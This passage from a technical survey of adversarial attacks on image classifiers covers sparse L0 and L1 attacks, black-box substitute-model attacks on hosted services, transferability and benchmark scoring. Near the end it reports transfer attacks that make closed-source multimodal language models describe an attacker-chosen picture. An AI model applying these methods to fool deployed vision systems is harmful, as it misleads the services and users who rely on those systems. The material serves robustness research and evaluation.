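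1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the margin loss f at the resulting adversarial image. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel contributes to the error.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last image that worked.

A pixel that changed by 0.5 where the slope is 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one that changed by 0.2 where the slope is 1 contributes 0.2. The attack freezes the first pixel, although it changed more. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler method of choosing pixels by the size of the change alone, but the attack then changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

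Going from 784 pixels to 16 by freezing one at a time takes 768 runs of the L2 attack. Each run starts from the previous solution to save time, since the new solution is usually close to it. Each run also finds the constant c by repeated doubling, as the L-infinity attack does. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it may miss a smaller set of pixels that would work.

The table compares the average number of changes with those of JSMA on the same networks.

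| Target | Images | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | MNIST | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| Easiest | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| Random | MNIST | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| Hardest | MNIST | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| Hardest | CIFAR-10 | 24 | 150 | 240 |

JSMA has to change between 2 and 10 times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the gap is widest for the hardest targets. Some of the difference is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack can brighten or darken any pixel by any amount, whereas JSMA in its usual form can only turn pixels fully white.

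The Carlini-Wagner attack also works on ImageNet photographs, where JSMA's search over pairs of pixels is too large to run. It succeeded on every image, changing an average of 48 pixels for the easiest target class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. The average for a random target is about 0.5% of the pixels in a photograph, compared with 2% for an image of a digit.

### Better saliency maps

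Other researchers kept JSMA's greedy search and changed how it scores pixels. In *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, Norton and Qi (2017) needed an attack fast enough for an interactive website that shows adversarial digits. Their version ranks the pixels by how strongly they raise the target class, takes the top few, and pairs each with every other pixel. With ten top pixels, it would score about 7,800 pairs per digit instead of 306,936. They report that the attack ran almost twice as fast with a comparable success rate.

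Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target class. Their untargeted version looks for pixel pairs that lower the correct class's score and raise the sum of the other classes' scores, and it stops as soon as the label is wrong. Their maximal version also removes the need to choose between brightening and darkening. In each round, it scores both changes for every pixel pair and every class, then makes the change with the highest score. It records past changes to avoid alternately brightening and darkening the same pixel.

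The next table gives the average number of changes. All versions succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. The targeted figures are for brightening and count only the easiest of the nine wrong labels. An attacker would have to try all nine to find it.

| Version | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
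| Untargeted, brightening | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

With probabilities, a single untargeted run comes close to the best of nine targeted ones. With logits, dropping the target cuts the number of changes by more than half on digits. This is probably because the attack has to make the correct class lose its lead, and the slope of that class is now one whole factor of the score instead of one term in a sum of nine. The maximal version chooses from the most options but does worse than the untargeted one on CIFAR-10. Picking the best-scoring pair in each round does not necessarily minimize the total number of changes.

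Combey and colleagues built two new versions of the targeted map. The weighted one replaces β with a sum in which each rival class counts in proportion to its probability:

βᵢ = Σ pⱼ ∂Zⱼ / ∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j other than t

Take their case of probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, where the attacker wants the second class, and suppose that brightening a certain pixel changes the other three logits at rates of −2, +1 and +5. The ordinary β is +4, so JSMA rejects the pixel. The weighted β is 0.50 × (−2) + 0.01 × 1 + 0 × 5 = −0.99, so the pixel qualifies. The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

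∂ log p_t / ∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t) ∂Z_t / ∂xᵢ − Σ pⱼ ∂Zⱼ / ∂xᵢ, summed over j other than t

If α is positive and the weighted β is negative, this derivative is positive, so a small step will raise the target's probability. JSMA's original conditions on the logits do not guarantee this increase.

The Taylor version also multiplies each slope by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the pixel can still increase. So a pixel at 0.9 with a slope of 5 counts for 0.5, while a black pixel (at 0) with a slope of 2 counts for 2. The results below cover all nine wrong labels as targets for each correctly classified test image, with at most 56 rounds.

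| Version | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

JSMA's 87% success rate on digits is ten points lower than the rate Papernot and colleagues reported for the same type of network. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their more accurate copy of LeNet. They also trained a slightly less accurate copy, and on that one JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and both new versions in more than 99.5%. Switching between copies of the same network design can therefore change the success rate almost as much as switching from the old attack to the new ones.

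Combey and colleagues also claim that their attacks are more than 50 times faster than Carlini-Wagner L0 on CIFAR-10. Making nine adversarial versions of one image, one for each wrong label, took about an hour and a half with Carlini-Wagner and 100 seconds with theirs, a ratio of 54. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack was so slow, they ran it on only 100 images. It succeeded 99.89% of the time and needed fewer changes, an average of 25 compared with 37 to 39 for the new attacks. The speed ratio also depends on how each attack is coded. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L0 attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than their own sped-up JSMA, and they declined to publish exact times because they had optimised some attacks more than others.

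When any wrong label counts, the new maps come closer to Carlini-Wagner. Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 traffic-sign images from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes:

| Attack | Success | Changes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 1.0 hours |
| Untargeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 13 minutes |
| Untargeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 2.1 hours |
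| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

The untargeted Taylor attack made about two more changes than Carlini-Wagner but took 1/395 of the time. It was also five times as fast as untargeted JSMA. It changed only a quarter fewer values than JSMA, and the extra multiplications take almost no time, so differences in the code may account for much of this speedup.

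### PGD-L0 and VFGA

PGD can also work with an L0 budget if its projection changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, let the attack take an ordinary gradient step on all pixels, then keep the k most useful changes and reset every other pixel to its original value. To rank the pixels of a grey image, they compare the step's proposed value y, the nearest valid value z and the original x:

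gain = (y − x)² − (y − z)²

Suppose a step would take one pixel from 0.9 to 1.7 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first pixel can only reach 1, so its gain is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. The second can reach 0.8, so its gain is 0.36, and the attack ranks it higher.

The attacker has to choose k in advance. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) criticises this because the attack may fail if k is too small and make unnecessary changes if k is too large. PGD-L0 also seems to miss many adversarial images. According to *Sparse-PGD* (2024), networks trained to resist PGD-L0 remain weak against stronger attacks of the same kind.

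Croce and Hein's other attack, CornerSearch, uses no gradients. It changes one pixel at a time to each of eight extreme colours, records the effect on the logits, and then tries random combinations of the most effective changes. They report that it outperformed earlier L0 attacks, including those that use gradients, which suggests that gradients are poor at predicting the effect of such large changes. But CornerSearch needs many queries on photographs; *Sparse-RS* (2020) puts the first stage at 401,408 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

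The voting folded Gaussian attack (VFGA) uses gradients to choose possible changes, then tests them on the network. In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) designed it for large images after finding that a one-pixel version of JSMA made no progress on an ImageNet photograph in more than 3,000 rounds. In each round, VFGA picks the most promising colour value to raise and the most promising one to lower, multiplying each slope by how far the value can still move. It then draws ten random step sizes for each, with larger steps more likely when the value can move further. It runs all 20 candidate images through the network and keeps the best. This testing can reveal when a full step overshoots, which an attack based on slopes alone would miss.

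On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, VFGA succeeded on every image, with a median of 11 changed values and 99 passes through the network. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It needed a median of 8 changed values but 1,927 passes.

### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues replaced L0 with a smooth function that nearly counts. For each colour value, it turns the change δᵢ into a number between 0 and 1:

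δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The function counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. It is about a thousand times steeper at 0.03 than at 0.5, so minimising it pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. An L2 penalty instead pushes hardest on the largest changes.

The attack, σ-zero, adds this count to a loss:

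minimise L(x + δ) + (1/d) Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here d is the number of colour values in the image, and L is the correct logit's lead plus 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. Dividing by d keeps the count below 1, so any adversarial image scores better than any image the network still labels correctly. The attack therefore doesn't need to search for a constant c. Until the label changes, gradient steps mostly serve to change it, and after that they only reduce the count.

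The smooth count has a weakness, because it leaves thousands of tiny changes that are close to zero without reaching it. σ-zero removes them with a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. Each of its 1,000 rounds goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss plus the count, and divide it by its largest entry.
2. Take a step and clip every value to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks during the run.
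3. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. If the label is wrong, raise τ by 0.01 times the step size. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.
5. Save the perturbation if it works and has fewer changes than the best so far.

If the largest entries of the first gradient are in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.2, and clipping does not interfere, the corresponding values change by 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold then resets the change of 0.2 to zero. A later round can still change that value. σ-zero can revise which values it changes throughout the run, whereas JSMA cannot undo a change and Carlini-Wagner L0 cannot unfreeze a pixel.

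Cinà and colleagues tested what each part of the attack contributes by leaving parts out. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. With the smooth count alone it changed about 3,000, so nearly all of the sparsity comes from the threshold. Without dividing the gradient by its largest entry, the median rose to 65. Keeping the threshold τ fixed during the run made little difference. The median stayed at 32 on this network and rose from 20 to 21 on another.

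The table shows the median number of values changed by σ-zero and other attacks that minimise L0, with the seconds per image in brackets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were trained to resist L2 or L-infinity attacks, and the ImageNet network was undefended.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 38 (0.23) | 63 (0.64) | no figure |
| FMN | 29 (0.21) | 26 (0.59) | 12 (0.73) |
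| VFGA | 27 (0.05) | 24 (0.59) | 14 (1.22) |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19 (0.77) | 16 (4.68) | 7 (232) |
| σ-zero | 16 (0.31) | 11 (0.73) | 5 (1.18) |

σ-zero finds the smallest perturbations in about the time that FMN takes. VFGA is quick on small images, but it used about 12 GB of graphics memory on CIFAR-10 and more than 40 GB on ImageNet, where σ-zero used less than 1 GB. The medians look more alarming than they should, because an image that the network already mislabels counts as needing zero changes. On ImageNet, that is roughly a quarter of the images.

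On the same CIFAR-10 network, with at most 24 values changed, σ-zero left 23% of images correctly labelled and PGD-L0 left 62%. σ-zero lost only one of 18 comparisons with fixed-budget attacks, by a narrow margin to a version of Sparse-PGD. Cinà and colleagues did not include JSMA or Carlini-Wagner L0 in their comparisons. They designed σ-zero as an untargeted attack, so these results do not show how few changes it would need to produce a chosen label.

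### L1 as a substitute for L0

An attacker can also limit L1, the sum of the absolute changes, which is convex and has a slope wherever a change is not zero. L1 attacks tend to concentrate the perturbation on few values, so researchers often treat them as sparse attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks' success depends on that concentration. They kept the L1 budget but capped the change to any single value. On a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1, a budget of 4 can change four values from 0 to 1. With a cap of 16/255, the attack has to spread the same total over at least 64 values.

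Capping the change to each value made little difference to attack success on ordinary networks. Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on six of these networks, and in all 18 cases some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. With the tightest cap that did so in each case, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. The attack has to apply the cap during its search. For one attack on CIFAR-10, clipping the finished perturbation to 16/255 gave a success rate of 47%, compared with 92% when the cap was applied from the start.

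Results were more mixed on networks trained to resist attacks. For two such networks, L1 Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. On ordinary networks, though, success within an L1 budget is a poor guide to how few pixels an attacker has to change, because a perturbation spread over many more values works almost as well. Shirian and colleagues mention SAIF, a sparse attack that controls the spread directly. It jointly optimises a soft mask, which selects the values to change, and a perturbation, whose largest change it limits.

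## Attacking a model whose insides are unknown

Most of the attacks described so far need the classifier's gradients, which are not available to an attacker who can only send images to an online service. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, attacked the substitute with an ordinary white-box method, and sent the resulting images to the target. This approach depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial image made for one model to fool another. Transfer worked well against the hosted digit classifiers of 2016. On photographs and current models, its success rate ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the attack, the models and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label.

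### Training the substitute

An attacker with a large collection of labelled images could simply train a substitute on those. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who can find only a hundred or so images of the right kind but can ask the target to label more. The difficulty is choosing which images to send. When they used random noise to produce the extra images, the substitutes failed to learn. Their procedure uses the substitute's own derivatives instead:

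1. Collect a small set of images, for example ten of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every new image to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the images and labels so far.
5. Make one altered copy of each image in the set, and add the copies to the set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, typically for six rounds.
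7. Run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the results to the target.

Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If Sₖ is the set after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x + λ · sign(∂F_c / ∂x), for every x in Sₖ}

Here F is the substitute's output, c is the label that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The derivative is the forward derivative's component for class c. With λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 if brightening it raises F_c, and to 0.3 if brightening it lowers F_c.

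Random pixel changes rarely alter a label, so the target would label almost every noisy 3 as a "3" and the attacker would learn little. The augmentation step changes the pixels in the direction that most affects the substitute's output. If the target's label for the new image differs from the substitute's, the next round of training moves the substitute's decision boundary. Over several rounds, the two boundaries should become more alike near the images, which matters more to the attacker than the substitute's accuracy.

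A positive λ, however, raises the score of the label that the target gave, so the step leads away from the substitute's boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds made the substitute a better copy. In one test on a digit network, the substitute agreed with the target on 89.28% of test digits, compared with 78.01% without the switching. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range, where clipping cancels the change. The negative steps may also help because they lead towards the boundary.

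### How many queries it takes

The set of images doubles in every round, growing from 100 to 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker keeps the old labels, so the total number of queries is also 6,400. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, which could be expensive or attract attention.

To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first few rounds and then augment only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. They choose the images by reservoir sampling, which goes through a list once and gives every item the same chance of selection. With n starting images, σ doubling rounds, κ new images in each later round and ρ rounds in total, the number of queries is

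n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries and ten rounds take 3,600. The smaller set makes a slightly worse copy. In the test above, agreement fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, which is still better than the original method achieved with all 102,400 queries.

Other attacks query the target without using a substitute. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides them into score-based attacks, which use the target's output scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its labels. These attacks search separately for each image. Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, may use 5,000 queries on one image. With a substitute trained on 2,000 queries, an attacker can make adversarial versions of any number of images, though not all of them will fool the target.

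### Results on three online services

MetaMind ran an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training digits and, 36 hours later, had access to a model with 94.97% accuracy whose design they did not know. They attacked it by training substitute models, using only the labels it returned. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad, in case the MNIST digits resembled the target's training data too closely. They then used FGSM at ε = 0.3 to make adversarial images from all 10,000 test digits.

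| Starting images | Queries after six rounds | Substitute's accuracy | Target's error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The figure of 9,600 follows from the doubling rule, so the best-known result, 84.24%, comes from the larger starting set, not the run with 6,400 queries. The error rates also include the few digits that the target would have mislabelled even unaltered. The distribution of wrong labels was very uneven. At ε = 0.25, the target labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and at larger budgets it labelled most digits as 4 or 8.

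Papernot and colleagues ran the same attack on MNIST models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. Both models were about 92% accurate. Each attack started from 100 test digits and again used FGSM at ε = 0.3. The substitute was either a neural network or a logistic regression, which is a softmax classifier with no hidden layer. The table gives the target's error rate.

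| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sign changes and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, a kind of classifier that white-box FGSM fools on almost every digit. So although the 96.19% is impressive for a black-box attack, it is weak evidence about deep networks. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model Google used.

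### Traffic signs, and what affects the success rate

The traffic-sign target was a neural network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves on 35,000 GTSRB images, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained three substitutes for six rounds, starting from 500 or 1,000 images. At ε = 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial images made with these substitutes. They had rescaled the pixel values by their standard deviation, so this ε is not 30% of the brightness range. The substitute that started from 500 images was only 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for the others, but its adversarial images transferred about as well or better.

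Under the doubling rule, an attacker who starts with 1,000 images ends up making 64,000 queries, more than the number of images used to train the target. An attacker who could label that many images by hand would not need the target's labels. The attack seems to need far fewer queries on digits.

Success also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation, ε. The error rate of a digit network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform mid-grey, so the second result means little.

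They then tried nine substitute designs against a local digit network and concluded that the choice had a limited effect. At ε = 0.4, however, error rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best substitute had the same design as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. An attacker who knows that the target classifies images would probably avoid those three, and the other six gave rates between 61% and 76%. (At larger values of ε, the designs that differed from the target's all levelled off between 72% and 80%.)

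Papernot and colleagues also compared FGSM with JSMA as the white-box attack on the substitute. JSMA normally stops as soon as the substitute's label changes, but here it continued until it had altered a fixed share of the pixels. Changing 7.14% of them (56 pixels) fooled the target on 14.70% of images, averaged over the substitutes, and changing 28.57% (224 pixels) raised this to 55.53%. Changing each chosen pixel by 0.7 instead of 1 roughly halved the rate.

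For a fair comparison, the two attacks were matched by L1 size. FGSM at ε = 0.4 has the same L1 size as JSMA changing 40% of the pixels by 1 each. Neither attack was consistently better, but FGSM needs much less computation. JSMA's main advantage is that it changes few pixels, and it loses most of that advantage when the images have to transfer to another model. In the white-box setting, it changed an average of 32 pixels to reach a chosen label, whereas in the transfer setting, changing 224 pixels often caused no error at all.

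### Why adversarial images transfer

The substitute and the target can be different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree (which sorts images by a series of yes-or-no tests) and nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training images). They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial images made for one logistic regression fooled the other logistic regressions more than 94% of the time. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%.

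Transfer between different kinds of model varied much more. Of the adversarial images made for logistic regression, the SVM mislabelled 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. When all five models voted, error rates still reached 44.14%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, and transfer to it was mostly weak, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow describe transfer between techniques as strong but uneven.

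An adversarial image made to cross one model's decision boundary transfers to the target model if it also crosses the target's boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart these boundaries are. For two MNIST networks, the first network's boundary lay an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second's lay only 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum should therefore often cross both. This explains why minimum-norm attacks transfer badly unless the attacker makes them overshoot, for example by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

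Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many independent directions lead to an error. Suppose a perturbation may have length ε, the gradient of the loss has length ‖g‖, and the image gets a wrong label once the loss has risen by γ. If the loss is roughly linear, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all raise it enough is

k = (ε‖g‖ / γ)², rounded down and at most the number of pixels

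If a full step along the gradient would raise the loss five times as much as necessary, k is 25. Each of the k perpendicular directions needs a cosine of at least 1/5 with the gradient, and their squared cosines cannot add up to more than 1. With 25 directions, the sum reaches that limit, since 25 × (1/5)² = 1.

With perturbations of length 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions on one fully connected MNIST network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks, which are more typical of image classifiers, the averages were only 15 directions on the first network and about two on the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. A length of 5 is also large compared with the average of 1.36 that the Carlini-Wagner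 attack needed on its own MNIST network.

It is less clear how far the gradients of different models agree. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients matched more often than they would by chance, mainly in the centre of the image, where the digit is. The agreement grew as they trained the substitute for more rounds. By contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to each other, with cosines close to 0. Yet the boundaries around the correct class lined up well in the example they plotted.

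These findings may be compatible. In an image with 150,528 colour values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table but would be about ten times the size expected by chance, and FGSM adds up many such small effects.

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that separately trained models end up with similar decision boundaries because of the data. In their account, images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can change, and different models learn the same patterns. Consistent with this, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of the pixels, which the networks share as input, transferred between image classifiers, but perturbations applied directly to a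 network's internal representations, which differ between networks, hardly transferred.

Adversarial images do not always transfer from one model to another, even when both models are vulnerable to attack. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial images did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

### Why chosen labels transfer less well

The experiments above counted any wrong label as a success. Liu and colleagues also tried to transfer a chosen label, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Images made for one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time when any wrong label counted, but 0% to 4% of the time when the second network had to give the chosen label.

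An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct class's region, and the boundary of that region is roughly the same across networks. A targeted attack has to move it into the region of one particular class among the other 999, and those regions vary more between networks. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels each network gave on a plane through one photograph. Near the photograph the networks often gave the same wrong label, but further away their labels differed. Each network gave at most 21 different labels on the plane, so an attack that moves in a single direction, as FGSM does, will usually miss the chosen label.

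They got better results by attacking several networks at once. For four networks that give the chosen label the probabilities p₁ to p₄, the attack minimises

−log((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4)

The fifth network, which the attack had not used, then gave the chosen label to 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet, with perturbations of about 30 levels. The rate depended on how closely the fifth network was related to the other four. Three of the five networks were versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, so an attack on one ResNet always used the other two.

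Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and set of labels they did not know. Of the images made with four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% got labels close to the target label. For images made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai gave one picture of a rose hip, altered to be classified as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), labels including "Buddha" and "temple". Liu and colleagues judged the matches by eye, so the percentages are approximate.

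### Transfer to larger and newer models

Studies on ImageNet usually skip substitute training. The attacker instead uses a public model trained on similar photographs and never queries the target. These studies therefore test whether adversarial images transfer between large models, but not whether an attacker could build a good substitute for such a model from a few thousand labels.

Wang and colleagues compared more than one hundred transfer attacks. For the untargeted results, they used ResNet-50 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, about a fifth of the ε = 0.3 used on digits. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The table gives each network's error rate.

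| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

FGSM, the attack behind the 2016 results on hosted models, does much worse here, especially against transformers. The basic iterative method fools the source network almost every time but transfers even less well than FGSM, because it fits the perturbation too closely to that network. The newer attacks avoid this overfitting. MEF looks for perturbations that still work after small further changes. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly altered copies of the image. A perturbation that works on all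 these copies is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one network.

Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks transferred less well than older ones, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. The choice of source model also affects transfer. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), adversarial images made on two vision transformers fooled Mixer and ResMLP more often than images made on convolutional networks did. Mixer and ResMLP use neither convolution nor attention.

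ImageNet's near-duplicate classes may also inflate the success rates of untargeted attacks, especially in tests of transfer, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, remain much harder to transfer to transformers. A new method in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) raised a standard targeted attack's average success rate on three transformers only from 0.6% to 1.0% in the hardest setting and from 2.8% to 7.7% in the easiest.

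Recent work has moved to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The attacker tries to make the model describe a different picture that the attacker has chosen. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over 1,000 pairs of pictures on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The earlier method with the highest average, which *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced in March, reached 45.2%.

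These rates are not comparable with those for classifiers, which either give the chosen label or don't. A description can match the chosen picture more or less closely, so researchers have to set a threshold for success. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on 3.3% of pairs with GPT-5.2 and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. In the same month, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported 69.20% on Claude 4.6. The attacks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how closely a description had to match.

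## Cost and success compared

Success rates for ordinary classifiers are also hard to compare between papers. JSMA has at least three published rates on MNIST digits: 97% from Papernot and colleagues, 87% from Combey and colleagues, and 76% from DeepSec, a testing platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019. The first two groups attacked different copies of LeNet. DeepSec limited the attack to changing about 78 pixels instead of 112, and its JSMA code was probably faulty.

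The choice of target and the stopping rule also affect the results. JSMA stops at its first success, while PGD usually runs for a set number of steps, and some programs then return the last image even if an earlier one was better. Researchers also count computation differently. One step of a typical gradient attack takes two passes through the model, one forward and one backward. An attack with 1,000 steps and five random starts therefore takes 10,000 passes, but if researchers count only steps per run, it looks equal to a single-start attack that takes 2,000.

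Papers that introduce a new attack nearly always report that it beats older ones. Cinà and colleagues argue that differences in how the attacks are tested bias these comparisons, and they built AttackBench to test attacks under the same conditions.

### Robustness curves and the optimality score

A robustness curve shows a model's accuracy under attack at every budget, whereas a success rate describes the attack at only one. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows, and it is lower for a stronger attack.

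Suppose we run two attacks, A and B, on four images that a model labels correctly. The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation each attack finds.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

At a budget of 2, A succeeds on two images and B on one. At a budget of 3, A still succeeds on two, but B succeeds on three. If researchers test only one of these budgets, their choice determines which attack appears more successful.

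AttackBench replaces the single budget with a score for the whole curve, called optimality. Nobody knows the true smallest perturbation for each image, so the score uses the smallest one that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances, in the last column of the example, give a "best curve", which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The score is

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)

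Here ρ₀ is the model's accuracy on unperturbed images, and both areas cover perturbation budgets from 0 to ε₀. The score is 0 for an attack that never succeeds, since its curve stays flat with area ρ₀ε₀, and 1 for an attack that finds the smallest known perturbation for every image.

In the example, ρ₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The area is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for the best curve, (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75 for A, and (2 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3 for B. A therefore scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.83, and B scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.67.

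A single difficult image can change which attack scores higher, so small gaps between high scores mean little. If a fifth image is added on which both attacks need a perturbation of 20, ε₀ becomes 20 and the scores rise to 0.96 for A and 0.97 for B, which puts B ahead. The larger range makes ordinary differences look small, and it also includes A's full distance of 6 on the fourth image.

### AttackBench

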